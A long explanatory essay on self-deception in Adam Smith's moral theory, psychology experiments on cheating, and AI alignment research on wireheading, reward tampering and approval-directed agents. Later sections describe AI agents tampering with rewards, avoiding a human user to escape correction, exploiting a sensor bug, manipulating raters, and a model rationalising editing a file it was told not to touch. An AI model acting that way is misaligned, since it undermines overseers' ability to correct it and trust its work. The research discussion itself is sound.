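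*When a good God makes bad people* reports that believers were more likely than nonbelievers to justify their own "passive immorality", and to commit everyday examples of it, such as keeping library books past their due date. The paper suggests that this is because believers feel entitled to take advantage of what God provides. If Anna were religious, she might decide that the forty pounds in her friend's coat had answered a prayer. Believers and nonbelievers differ in many ways besides religion, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. But an experiment in the same series found that leading people to attribute events to God made selfish and harmful behaviour seem less immoral to them.

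The closest match to Smith's case is a pair of studies by Justin Ludwig, Jonah Koetke and Karina Schumann, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Feeling forgiven by God can reduce the likelihood of apologizing*. In the first, 435 Christians, Jews and Muslims recalled a time they had hurt someone and not yet resolved it. They reported how much they felt God had forgiven them and how much they had forgiven themselves, then wrote an email to the person they had hurt, believing the researchers would send it. People who felt more forgiven by God had forgiven themselves more, and people who had forgiven themselves more wrote worse apologies, with less remorse.

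In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 531 people to imagine that God had forgiven them, to imagine that he had not, or to do neither. Imagining forgiveness was again associated with more self-forgiveness, and so with less apologizing. It also made people more grateful, and gratitude was associated with humility and slightly better apologies. A lenient verdict from an imagined judge can therefore improve or worsen how someone treats the person he has wronged.

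Neither study tested whether people distort the judge's verdict in their own favor. In the first, some people may have forgiven themselves and then assumed that God had too, as Epley's results would suggest, but the correlation would be the same if they had first believed that God forgave them. In the second, the experimenters supplied the verdict. Forgiveness also differs from approval, because a person who feels forgiven has accepted that he did something wrong.

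Some evidence suggests that believers cannot simply decide to feel forgiven by God. *Development of the self-directed RECEIVE Forgiveness workbook* cites a study that followed 104 American Christians in daily life. In about a third of the cases where they had met conditions for God's forgiveness, such as confessing to him, they did not feel forgiven. According to their doctrine they were forgiven, and presumably most of them wanted to be. If people could make the judge agree with whatever they liked, such cases would probably be much rarer.

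### Imagining what a rival thinks

People might do better to imagine someone whose interests conflict with their own, since that person would at least not be on their side. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) tried this in *When perspective taking increases taking*, with groups that had to share something scarce. In an experiment that Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes in *When we expect selfish behavior*, participants in a baking contest divided up high-quality chocolate chips. Some considered only how much it would be fair for them to take, while others first considered what would be fair for everyone else.

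The people who had thought about everyone else named a smaller fair share for themselves, but then took more chips than the other participants did. Epley and colleagues' explanation is that people who consider a competitor's thoughts expect him to be greedy, so they take more to protect themselves. The researchers call this reaction "reactive egoism". The effect was weaker when the groups were cooperating. MindBlog (2013) describes later experiments in which considering a competitor's perspective led people to behave unethically for much the same reason.

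Smith would not have recommended asking a competitor, because a competitor is not an impartial spectator. But these bakers had a fairer idea of their share than the others did and still took more, so the problem was their fear of what everyone else would do, not a corrupted standard. A better imagined judge would not have made the other contestants more trustworthy.

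## Real observers and fixed rules as correctives

Smith's own remedy for a biased inner judge is the company of people who have no stake in the matter. Because such people are not always nearby or not always enough, he also recommends general rules of conduct.

### The company of strangers

Smith writes that the man within often needs to be "awakened and put in mind of his duty" by the presence of a real spectator. People who are alone tend to exaggerate the favours they have done and the injuries they have suffered, and company, especially a stranger's, corrects this.

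The adults at home are partial to a child and put up with most of its passions. Its schoolmates don't, and because it wants them to like it, it learns to tone its feelings down. A grieving man likewise becomes calmer at once, almost mechanically, when a visitor walks in. If he is weak, he soon goes back to weeping in front of the visitor, while a slightly firmer man can usually stay calm until the visit is over. Smith thinks that a person with years of practice can see himself as others do without a visitor, so real observers train the inner judge as well as waking it.

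Suppose Anna tells a colleague, who has never met her friend, that she found forty pounds in a coat the friend lent her. The colleague asks whether she has given the money back yet. Anna has learned no new facts, but the colleague takes it for granted that the money is her friend's, and Anna now finds it hard to go on thinking about something else.

This works only because Anna told the story honestly. If she had said she found some of her own cash in a borrowed coat, the colleague would have congratulated her. An observer who depends on Anna for the facts can correct the standard she judges by, but not her account of what happened. An audience can also make matters worse, since people in the Munich experiment became more confident in private when they expected to have to persuade someone.

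People also choose whom to talk to. Smith advises the unfortunate to go among strangers and not to avoid even their enemies. He tells the prosperous to avoid flatterers and people who hope to gain from them, and to seek out people who don't depend on them. The people who most need this advice are probably the least likely to take it. If Anna wants to feel better about the money, she will tell the story to someone who also thinks her friend is stingy.

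### How much other people's opinions should count

Smith says that other people's agreement matters to us in proportion to our own uncertainty. He compares poets with mathematicians. A poet can hardly ever be sure that his work is good, so he depends on what the public thinks of it. According to Smith, Racine was so disgusted by the cool reception of his tragedy *Phèdre* that he resolved to stop writing for the stage. A mathematician can prove that he is right, and so doesn't care much about public approval. Smith had heard that years of public neglect of the *Principia* never disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour. Newton is an odd choice, since he quarrelled bitterly with other scientists over credit, but the general contrast is plausible.

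Smith observes that poets form cabals to promote their own work and run down their rivals', while mathematicians have little reason to. When only opinion can settle whether a person has done well, he has a motive to manipulate it. Conduct seems closer to poetry in this respect, since Anna could check a receipt but could not prove how angry she is entitled to be about an unpaid dinner.

Real observers can also be wrong, and their blame can shake someone who has done nothing wrong. Smith's example is Jean Calas, an innocent man whom a French court condemned to death for murdering his son. When a monk urged him to confess just before his death, Calas asked whether the monk could really believe he was guilty. Smith thinks the disgrace troubled him more than the cruelty of the punishment.

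Smith thinks blame troubles even a man who knows he is innocent, because he knows what he has done but can't be sure what he is capable of doing. His friends' trust relieves this doubt, and their distrust makes it worse. Smith adds that blame affects sensitive and worthy people most. So the people who are easiest to talk out of a bad act are also the easiest to make doubt themselves when they are right. Smith can offer them only an appeal to God, as a higher court than public opinion or conscience.

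### Nations and factions

Smith thinks moral feelings are most easily corrupted when a partial spectator is close by and the impartial one is far away. His first example is war, where neutral countries are the only impartial spectators but are too distant for anyone to care what they think. Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his hostility to the enemy, and he can please them best by enraging the enemy. They admire an ambassador who tricks a foreign minister. They think a man is a fool if he would rather be cheated than cheat, though everyone would love him in private life.

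Smith thinks factions within a country are worse. He says that even the most ferocious patriot never seriously asked whether to keep promises to a foreign enemy, but learned men have often debated whether to keep them to rebels or heretics. He remarks that rebels and heretics are whichever side turns out to be weaker. A few people in a divided country stay fair-minded, but both parties despise them for it, so they have no influence.

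A partisan has plenty of observers, but they all make the same mistakes. Suppose that nine onlookers each judge a quarrel correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but if they all belong to one party and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single onlooker. Their agreement will feel just as convincing in either case. A partisan who consults more people on his own side therefore becomes more confident but no more accurate.

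He can't easily appeal to a higher judge either. Smith says that partisans attribute all their own prejudices to God, and Epley's participants did the same, more mildly, two and a half centuries later.

### Learning rules from other people's conduct

Smith presents general rules as nature's remedy for self-deceit. For example, a woman sees someone betray a friend and is disgusted. The people around her are disgusted too, which satisfies her that she has seen the act properly. She would hate for others to feel that way about her, so she resolves never to do anything similar. She forms a general rule after enough cases like this.

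Smith insists that we react to particular wrongs before we form rules against them. He imagines a man who witnesses a murder for the first time. The victim had loved and trusted the murderer, and as he dies he complains more about his friend's treachery than about the wound. The witness doesn't need to recall a rule against killing the innocent to find this horrible, and the rule he forms later summarises what he felt.

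People form such rules by judging acts in which they have no stake, so self-love has little to distort. Babcock's students had a similar advantage when they read the case before learning which side they were on. Bréban and Jaffro (2025) point out in *Rules Within or Without?* that although rules originate in the judgments of spectators, a person who follows a rule no longer consults a spectator. This makes rules useful against self-deceit, because the imagined spectator is what passion corrupts.

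A rule in this sense lets a person's calmer feelings about other people's conduct compete with a strong feeling about her own, rather than having reason overrule emotion. Khalil (2009), in *Self-deceit and self-serving bias*, argues that Smith regarded the emotions as the building blocks of rational decisions, not as obstacles to them. In Khalil's reading, people adopt refined sentiments in light of how they judge others and then how they should judge themselves.

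Smith gives some everyday examples. A friend calls when you are in a bad mood, and his politeness strikes you as impertinent. You would be rude to him if you acted on that impression, but the rules of hospitality stop you. In another example, a man with a cold temperament feels hardly any gratitude to someone who has shown him great kindness. He still visits his benefactor regularly, speaks well of him, and repays him when he can, because he respects the rule that one should. Smith thinks this man will neglect some of the small attentions that real gratitude would prompt. But nearly everyone can learn to respect a rule, even though most people can't feel exactly the right thing on every occasion.

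### The man of furious resentment

Smith shows how a rule works through the case of a man who wants to kill an enemy. Parts of this case appeared earlier as examples of a corrupted judge and of someone who knowingly does wrong. Smith describes the man with and without a rule, and changes nothing else about him.

A man is so angry at an enemy, who has perhaps provoked him only slightly, that the enemy's death seems a small compensation. If he had never considered killing someone before, he would imagine a spectator who approved of it.

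But he has seen how horrible revenge looks when other people take it, has heard everyone around him condemn it, and has resolved never to take part in it. The killing still seems just to him, but he can easily see that it belongs to a class of acts he has ruled out, without having to judge the provocation fairly. Smith expects most people in this position to stop.

Even if the man is angry enough to break the rule, he can't help respecting it. He trembles before he acts, because he foresees that he will soon regard himself as he has regarded other murderers. The rule hasn't saved his enemy, but it has largely corrected his self-deceit, because he now knows that he is doing wrong.

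### Why knowing a rule is not enough

Bréban and Jaffro ask how a summary of past reactions can hold back a man in a rage. They consider objections that three earlier philosophers raised against relying on rules, and reconstruct how Smith might have answered them.

Butler objects that people can sincerely accept a rule without noticing that it applies to them. His sermon on self-deceit uses the biblical story of King David, who had taken Bathsheba, the wife of Uriah. The prophet Nathan told David about a rich man with a large flock who stole a poor man's only lamb. David was furious with the rich man, and Nathan had to tell him that he had done the same thing. Bréban and Jaffro think that Smith would answer by appealing to habit, since he says that rules help once people have fixed them in their minds by habitual reflection. This seems only a partial answer, because David apparently condemned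 theft readily but needed someone to point out that he was the thief. Rules may work best alongside a real observer who can say when they apply.

Hobbes objected that nobody can bind himself, because anyone who makes a promise to himself can also release himself from it. Bréban and Jaffro reply that Smith's rules are social. If Anna resolves to give up chocolate, she can change her mind tomorrow, but she can't repeal the rule against keeping other people's money. They infer that breaking such a rule once doesn't make a person more likely to break it again, because the rule is still there. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of personal rules, by contrast, each lapse gives a person less reason to trust his own resolve.

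Smith seems to have been less confident. Fleischacker reads him as saying that each violation of a rule makes the next one easier, and Smith writes that someone who habitually commits a disgraceful act can hardly feel the disgrace. One person can gradually stop caring about a rule even while it survives in society.

Hutcheson argued that knowledge alone never moves anyone to act. Bréban and Jaffro consider this the most important objection and answer it with what they call *deontic emotions*, which are emotions about keeping or breaking rules. The chief one is reverence for the rule itself, and the others are hope and fear about what will follow. People feel these emotions at the moment of choice, so the emotions can compete with anger, unlike a calculation about next year.

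Religion strengthens fixed rules. Bréban and Jaffro say that someone who believes God commands a rule expects to be caught if he breaks it, though not necessarily to be punished more severely. They also warn that reverence makes people keep a rule whether or not it is a good one.

### Exceptions and excuses

Some rules give people more room for excuses than others. Smith thinks the rules of justice are exact. If you owe a man ten pounds, you must pay him ten pounds, on the agreed date or when he asks for it. The rules of the other virtues are loose. Those of gratitude are the most precise, but even they don't settle whether, when or how much you should lend to a friend who once lent you money. Smith compares the rules of justice to grammar, which anyone can learn to get right, and the other rules to a critic's advice on writing elegantly.

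By this division, the money in the coat is a matter of justice. When Anna tells herself that friends don't keep accounts over small sums, she is using a loose rule of friendship to get around an exact rule about property. Smith calls this kind of quibbling, like a dishonest lawyer's, "chicaning", and he warns that a man often becomes a villain as soon as he begins to do it, even in his own heart. A thief thinks he does no harm by taking what a rich man will never miss, and an adulterer thinks the same if the husband never finds out. Smith says that people who start to reason like this may end up capable of anything.

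An exact rule can still give the wrong answer. If a friend leaves his car keys with you and asks for them back when he is drunk, you should not hand them over, even though they are his. Smith allows exceptions to the rules of justice only if they are as exact as the rules themselves. Perhaps he could add one for drunk drivers, but he could not list every such case in advance.

He can reply that a tempted person is bad at recognising real exceptions. Suppose a man is tempted to break a rule 100 times, and would be right to break it once. He finds the case for breaking it convincing on that occasion, but also on 30 of the other 99. Only one of the 31 arguments that convince him is sound, or about 3%. He will make one mistake if he never breaks the rule, and 30 if he trusts his own arguments. Whether he should follow the rule strictly also depends on how serious the mistakes are, since one case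 of drunk driving may matter more than 30 petty thefts. But the fact that an argument convinces him gives him little reason to act on it.

Fleischacker extends this worry to moral philosophy as a whole. Smith had complained that many books of casuistry, which try to work out exactly what duty requires in particular cases, teach people to quibble with their consciences. Fleischacker thinks that any moral theory can do this, because it encourages a person to ask what everyone should do instead of what he is doing. In his example, a man has been gossiping about a colleague's past out of jealousy. He asks what the norm against gossip is for, decides that people sometimes need to know about misconduct, and never thinks about his jealousy.

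Fleischacker points out that most moral problems are not dilemmas. People usually know that they shouldn't cheat on their taxes, but they need help not doing it. This seems right about taxes but is less convincing about mistaken rules, because someone has to step back from a bad rule to see what is wrong with it.

Fleischacker also describes a decision that really was hard. When his mother was dying, his sister was in favour of giving her a dose of morphine that would relieve her pain but probably shorten her life, and he was against it. He preferred to rely on Jewish tradition and his rabbi's advice because he did not trust himself to reach an unselfish answer. He suggests that in such a case almost any set of rules might help as a check on self-deceit. But by his own account, certain Jewish traditions already supported his side, and a rule is a real check only if a person accepts its authority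 before he knows which answer he wants.

### Rules from a corrupt society

Smith's account of how people form rules assumes that they hear those around them condemn what is wrong. If they hear approval instead, they will presumably form a bad rule in the same way. Harpham argues in his essay for AdamSmithWorks that general rules grow out of the desire for praise and the fear of blame, rather than the desire to deserve praise. Different societies can therefore form different rules, and a society's rules can conflict with a person's conscience. Gerschlager, in *Adam Smith's account of self-deceit and informal institutions*, suggests that Smith overestimated how well rules remedy self-deceit, because informal norms can amplify it as well as restrain it.

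Smith knew that a sense of duty can lead people badly astray. He discusses Voltaire's play *Mahomet*, in which two innocent young people murder an old man because they believe God has commanded it. They are fond of him, and he turns out to be their father. Smith also imagines a Catholic who thinks it his duty to kill Protestants during the St Bartholomew's Day massacre but saves some of them out of pity. Smith is glad that the man followed his feelings, which were better than his rule, but won't fully admire him because he acted against what he believed was right.

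Smith's own account of factions suggests that they can distort the sense of duty this badly, although he thinks almost nothing but false religion can. A young man who grows up in a civil war hears everyone he respects praise treachery towards the other side, and sees them despise anyone who objects. By Smith's account of how rules form, the young man should come to revere a rule in favour of treachery, even without religion. Rules protect people much less from passions that everyone around them shares than from their own passions of the moment.

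### The Ten Commandments experiment

In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely published a well-known experiment that seemed to show that merely reminding people of moral rules makes them more honest. They thought that people cheat enough to profit but not so much that they can no longer think of themselves as honest. If so, drawing people's attention to honesty should make them cheat less.

In one experiment, 229 people received a sheet of number puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of numbers in which they had to find two that added up to 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every puzzle they reported solving. Beforehand, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read in high school. After the task, some tore out the puzzle sheet and kept it, so nobody could check their score, while the rest handed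 it in.

| | Listed ten books | Listed the Ten Commandments |
|---|---|---|
| Handed in the sheet | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Kept the sheet | 4.22 | 2.77 |

The figures are the average numbers of puzzles solved or reported as solved. Among people who could cheat, those who had listed books reported solving 1.45 more puzzles than those who had listed commandments, who appeared not to have cheated at all. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 1,600 times by 2018, and it contributed to a set of policy recommendations for President Obama.

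Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,786 students in 25 laboratories (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). The original researchers supplied their materials and approved the plan. In the main analysis, which covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories, those who could cheat reported solving 0.11 more puzzles after listing the commandments than after listing books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even a reduction of 0.09 would be only about a sixteenth of the original effect. The original experiment had fewer than 60 people in each group, assuming equal groups, and its result was probably a fluke.

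The replication is strong evidence against the idea that a quick reminder of moral rules makes people honest. It is also some evidence against Smith, since one might expect a rule to work better when a person has just thought about it. But it doesn't test his main claim, because presumably everyone in the experiment already knew that cheating was wrong. It compared people who were reminded of a rule with people who weren't, rather than people with a rule and people without one. A student could also write down "thou shalt not steal" without connecting it with adding one to a puzzle score, as David failed to connect the stolen lamb with Bathsheba.

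A better test of Smith's remedy would let people judge others before they faced the temptation themselves. Researchers could have half the participants watch a stranger inflate his score and hear other people condemn him, then give everyone the puzzles in private. If those who had watched the stranger cheated no less than the rest, that would be evidence against the remedy.

Some evidence suggests that a rule is not enough on its own. Batson's participants ignored the coin even after hearing a rule of fairness, but apparently not when they then faced a mirror.

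*Music As a Sacred Cue?*, a 2016 study in the United States, the Czech Republic and Mauritius, used a similar puzzle task to test whether religious music reduces cheating. It found no significant overall difference between religious music and the other conditions. But more religious participants cheated less after hearing religious music, while religiosity made no significant difference in the other conditions. Bréban and Jaffro's reading of Smith would predict this, because a reminder should work only on people who already revere what it reminds them of. The evidence is thin, however, since researchers who find no overall effect can often find one in some part of their sample.

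### Fixed limits and judgment in rules for AI models

Companies that train language models also have to decide how far to rely on fixed rules. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic mostly favours judgment over rules and explains the reasons for its requests. But it also sets a few limits the model must never cross, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic asks the model to keep to these limits even when it meets a compelling argument for crossing one, including an argument it came up with itself.

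This is close to Smith's advice about justice, and the same arithmetic supports it. If good reasons for helping to make such a weapon are extremely rare, and clever users and faulty reasoning produce convincing arguments more often than that, then nearly every convincing argument for helping will be wrong. The model can admit that it has no answer to an argument and still refuse.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI says it made these changes because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec still sets firm boundaries and keeps the models under human oversight.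 Within those boundaries, a model should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest evidence of it.

The two companies differ less than this contrast may suggest, since both combine a few firm limits with a great deal of judgment, as Smith did. But the word "ordinarily" leaves some room for chicanery. Suppose a user has told a model not to edit a certain file, but editing it would let the model finish its task quickly. The model might reason that the user mainly cares about getting the task finished. Anna reasoned in much the same way when she decided her friend would want her to have the money.

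An absolute limit leaves less room for this kind of reasoning, but it covers only a few acts, and it fixes the standard for judging an act without ensuring that the facts are described accurately. A model that would never knowingly help make a weapon may still help make one if it convinces itself that the person asking is developing a vaccine, and it will believe it came nowhere near the limit.

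## Why an agent might not corrupt the judge it imagines

An agent that could raise its reward by imagining a more lenient judge might not want to. Suppose someone offers an honest man a pill that would let him lie without feeling guilty. He would feel better about himself after taking it, but he will probably refuse, because he doesn't want to become a liar. He judges the pill by his current standards, not the ones it would give him. Several AI researchers have proposed building machines that choose this way, and Steven Byrnes thinks people already do so when they act out of pride.

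### Pride and self-image

Byrnes thinks the drive behind pride, which he calls Approval Reward, is part of the brain's innate reward function, along with the pleasure of eating when hungry. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he gives the example of talking to someone called Zoe. He feels good if she seems to feel good, and bad if she seems to feel bad. Later, when Zoe is absent, he gets a fainter version of the same feeling from imagining what she would think. He suspects that this happens to most people thousands of times a day, often without their noticing. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, he thinks because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

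Zoe can see only what he does, but his reward function responds to what he thinks. In Byrnes's view, this is why people want to have admirable desires and don't just want others to see them doing admirable things.

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain how people stick to long plans. He thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car is rewarded from the start, even though saving seems unpleasant, because they are already proud of the plan and tell friends about it, or imagine telling them. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because people can feel proud of almost any plan they stick to, whatever keeps them going.

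Pride also shapes what people think they are like. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, he will probably see walking as something he really wants to do and reading as a bad habit. He would think the opposite if his friends were bookish.

Byrnes now thinks that when the man pictures himself, he can hardly help picturing how he looks to others. Picturing himself on a walk therefore feels good, picturing himself in bed with a book feels bad, and the man regards the desires that feel good in this way as truly his own. This can look like self-deception. Evolutionary psychologists such as Trivers propose that people have an evolved instinct for self-deception, which Byrnes rejects as implausible neuroscience. He has also given up the simpler explanation he used to prefer, that people would like to have admirable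 qualities and so talk themselves into believing they have them.

On this account, a person can have a flattering picture of himself without misreading any evidence or bending any standard, as with the man who really does like walking. But the account doesn't cover Anna, who had to get either a fact or a rule wrong to feel comfortable about keeping the money. Byrnes doesn't deny that motivated reasoning happens. He suggests that someone might work up anger at a rule-breaker because an admired friend would approve of it, which is close to what Smith says about reviving old hatreds.

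Approval Reward is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes it to a few small groups of cells deep in the brain, and as far as he knows, nobody has identified them.

### Scoring a plan by the judge as it is now

*Wireheading* means raising a reward signal by interfering with how it is produced instead of doing what it was meant to reward. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centre by pressing a lever did so until they forgot to eat and sleep.

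Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. In the easy problem, an agent tries to maximise the output of its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. If it can edit the rule, its best plan is to make the rule give every outcome a high score. Designers could penalise each kind of tampering, but they would have to think of every kind in advance, and the agent might keep getting cleverer. A better solution is to have the agent score each plan with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite the function then usually gets a low score, because the scores the new function would give don't count.

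Suppose Anna has not yet decided what to do with the forty pounds. She could return it today, or she could spend a month with cynical acquaintances who think only fools return money, knowing that by the end she will agree with them and keep it. By her present standards, the month's company is worth 1 point, returning the money is worth 2, and keeping it is worth −6. By the standards she would have after the month, keeping the money is worth 9.

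| Plan | Score by her present judge | Score by the judge she would end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Give the money back today | 2 | 2 |
| Make the judge lenient, then keep the money | 1 − 6 = −5 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

Anna will corrupt her judge if she chooses the plan that will leave her most satisfied with herself, because that plan scores 10 and giving the money back scores 2. If she scores both plans by the standards she has now, she will give the money back, because corrupting the judge then scores −5.

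By her present standards, the second plan gets worse the more likely it is to work. If the month had only an even chance of changing her, and she would otherwise return the money at the end of it, she would score the plan at −1, halfway between −5 and 3.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put this into mathematics. An ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum over future times *t* of

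*R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ),

where *S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and *Θ*ₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The agent can raise this sum by changing *Θ*ₜ. The alternative is to maximise the sum of

*R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₖ),

where *k* is the moment of choosing. Nothing the agent does can affect *Θ*ₖ, because it has already been settled. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, in 2007, for programs that could rewrite their own code.

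A simple computer game illustrates an awkward consequence of the change. A robot pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. Passing a human user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on two squares that change what it is rewarded for.

An ordinary robot uses the squares that change its reward function to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. A robot that scores plans by its present reward function, and foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour, leaves those squares alone. But it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a correction would be very bad by its present standards. Scoring plans by the present judge therefore protects that judge from improvement as well as corruption. If Anna already believed that small sums between friends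 don't count, the same reasoning would give her a motive to avoid the colleague who might correct her.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a robot that plans as if it will always keep its present aims, even though it may not. This robot has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the squares. It passes the user, gets corrected, and collects diamonds as its designers intended.

But such an agent also does nothing to guard its standards. If Anna plans this way, she assumes she can enjoy the month's company and still return the money afterwards, for a score of 1 + 2 = 3. That is better than returning it today, so she goes, and at the end of the month she keeps the money, though she never planned to corrupt her judge. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

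### Where the protection has gaps

The mathematical results depend on assumptions that people often fail to meet. One is that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues point out that if others can see what an agent values, it may want to change its values to convince them that it will cooperate. Trivers's theory of self-deception similarly relies on others being able to detect a person's inner states, since he thinks sincere people are more persuasive. A salesman who wants to provide for his family could therefore have a good reason, by his present standards, to start believing in a product he now thinks is poor.

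Another assumption is that the reward function scores the state of the world regardless of how later reward functions will score it. This holds for a man who wants to be honest. It may not hold if he wants to feel proud of his honesty, because even his present judge will then favour a future in which he feels proud more easily. Most people who value honesty probably want, to some degree, both to be honest and to feel proud of it.

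Protecting the judge's standard also doesn't protect the report the judge receives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The car's reward function hasn't changed, but the information going into it is false.

Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in 2012: reward the agent according to what it believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. A robot that tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera still knows they are pictures, so it gets no reward for them. Similarly, if Anna thinks clearly about throwing away the receipt she found with the notes, she will see that this can't make the money hers. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the remedy can work if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes gets evidence of how it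 is really doing.

But a judge that relies on beliefs can judge wrongly if those beliefs are false. The man with the furious letter judges it by his present standards and still gets the wrong answer.

### Putting a person in the judge's place

Demski's hard problem arises when designers want an agent to satisfy a human rather than a formula. An agent that tries to get the best possible rating from a person can do so by deceiving or brainwashing them. It can corrupt the person in this way without tampering with its own scoring rule.

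Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an alternative in *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh as he is now would rate being brainwashed very badly, so Arthur doesn't brainwash him, even though a brainwashed Hugh might be delighted with the result.

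Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, and Christiano imagines him relaxing on a beach while Arthur works. The drawback is that Arthur does only what would look good to Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are best, which may not be the best moves. Christiano hopes to lessen this drawback by imagining Hugh with more time, assistants and computers.

Christiano notes, though, that someone who thought about a question for a very long time might change his priorities or become convinced that he was living in a simulation, so Christiano prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk. A judge with unlimited time would be closer to an ideal observer but harder to predict, and so presumably easier to imagine agreeing with whatever one wants.

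Hugh will make mistakes, and a clever machine could look for actions that he would wrongly rate highly. To prevent this, Christiano proposes that Arthur choose its internal steps by Hugh's approval too. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, so Arthur would not carry one out.

All this makes Arthur only as stable as Hugh's opinions. If Hugh would approve of a change in how Arthur makes decisions, Arthur will make it. That is useful if Hugh wants to fix a fault, but dangerous if Hugh doesn't foresee the change's consequences.

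### Alex and the Hugh in his head

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for building such agents would work very well. But in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to save the basic idea by arguing that human pride already works this way.

Byrnes imagines a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest. Byrnes thinks this pride must come from at least one person who values honesty and whom Alex greatly admires. He calls this person Hugh, like the human in Christiano's example. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he might be able to get it by tricking the real Hugh into thinking him more honest than he is. But Alex has to think about the plan before he can carry it out, and as soon as he does, the Hugh he imagines is appalled. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex, even if he is certain it would succeed.

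Imagined Hugh plays the same role as Anna's present judge, because he responds to the plan itself and not to what the real Hugh would believe afterwards. Byrnes concedes that Alex may go ahead if he has strong enough reasons, but the imagined disapproval still counts against the trick.

The argument seems right about many ordinary cases. People who want a friend's respect often dislike the idea of winning it by fraud, without needing to calculate the chance of discovery. The argument also gives Byrnes the example he mainly wants, an intelligent creature that desires people's approval but doesn't always manipulate them to get it.

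But it protects only the real Hugh. Alex could leave him alone and change the imagined one, or replace the imagined one with somebody less strict. Imagined Hugh would presumably be appalled again if Alex thought of this as a way to get away with lying, but he might not object if Alex thought of it as outgrowing an old hero. Byrnes says in the 2025 essay that Approval Reward creates no particular force for keeping one's desires as they are. Someone will generally want to change his values if the people he admires would be impressed by the change.

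In a comment under that essay, a reader describes replacing his imagined judge on purpose. He used to imagine the approval of an abstract person, and switched to a fictional type he chose. He says he then very quickly became strange to other people. He began to feel proud of doing things that benefited himself, and the deaths of people he loved hardly affected him. He calls the result a mess, but not a failure.

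This is one anonymous commenter's account of his own mind, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, people can deliberately corrupt an inner judge, or at least replace it. The account doesn't clearly contradict Byrnes, because the commenter also says he had been "pathologically selfless" before. He may have judged by his old standards that he ought to care more about himself. If so, the old judge approved the change without foreseeing what the new judge would be like.

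### What keeps imagined Hugh accurate

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised another objection in a comment on Byrnes's 2026 post. He asked what feedback would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. He also doubted that imagined approval mainly motivates people who work on philosophy or long-term strategy. He thought they mostly want the approval of real people.

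Byrnes replied that some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He isn't much concerned with what people mainly do, because if a few people can do this, a brain can do it, and he can try to learn how. He added that such motives grow out of a lifetime of real approval, even though they are not plans to get more of it.

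This answers the doubt about motivation well, but it doesn't answer the question about feedback. A person who ignores everyone's contempt on principle may be a hero or a fanatic, and his pride will feel much the same either way. The independence that keeps Alex honest when nobody is watching would also keep him confident if his idea of Hugh were wrong. This is why Smith thought the man within needs real spectators.

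A machine would have the same difficulty. Byrnes points out that even one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that a useful AI system might have to evaluate billions or trillions. No human supervisor could inspect them all, so the machine would need a learned model of the supervisor. Byrnes asks what happens when the model's predictions differ from the supervisor's actual judgments, and says he doesn't know.

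In an example from Demski, people teach a machine what "building a bridge" means by showing it labelled examples. The machine could learn the intended idea, or it could learn that the phrase means whatever those people labelled as building a bridge. The unwanted idea fits the examples at least as well, including any that people mislabelled. More examples can't rule it out, because it matches whatever labels people give them.

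A model of Hugh trained on his past ratings could fail in the same way. It might learn what makes Hugh give a high rating, including when someone had fooled him, so the imagined Hugh would not object to an effective trick. An agent might also steer what it learns. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that it could avoid asking a question if it expected an unwelcome answer.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes explains why correcting the model often is not enough to fix it. If the machine keeps learning from new ratings, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the ratings no longer reflect what people meant by them. If it stops learning, the old lessons will lose their meaning as the world and the machine's understanding change. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards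 continued learning, partly because humans already do this.

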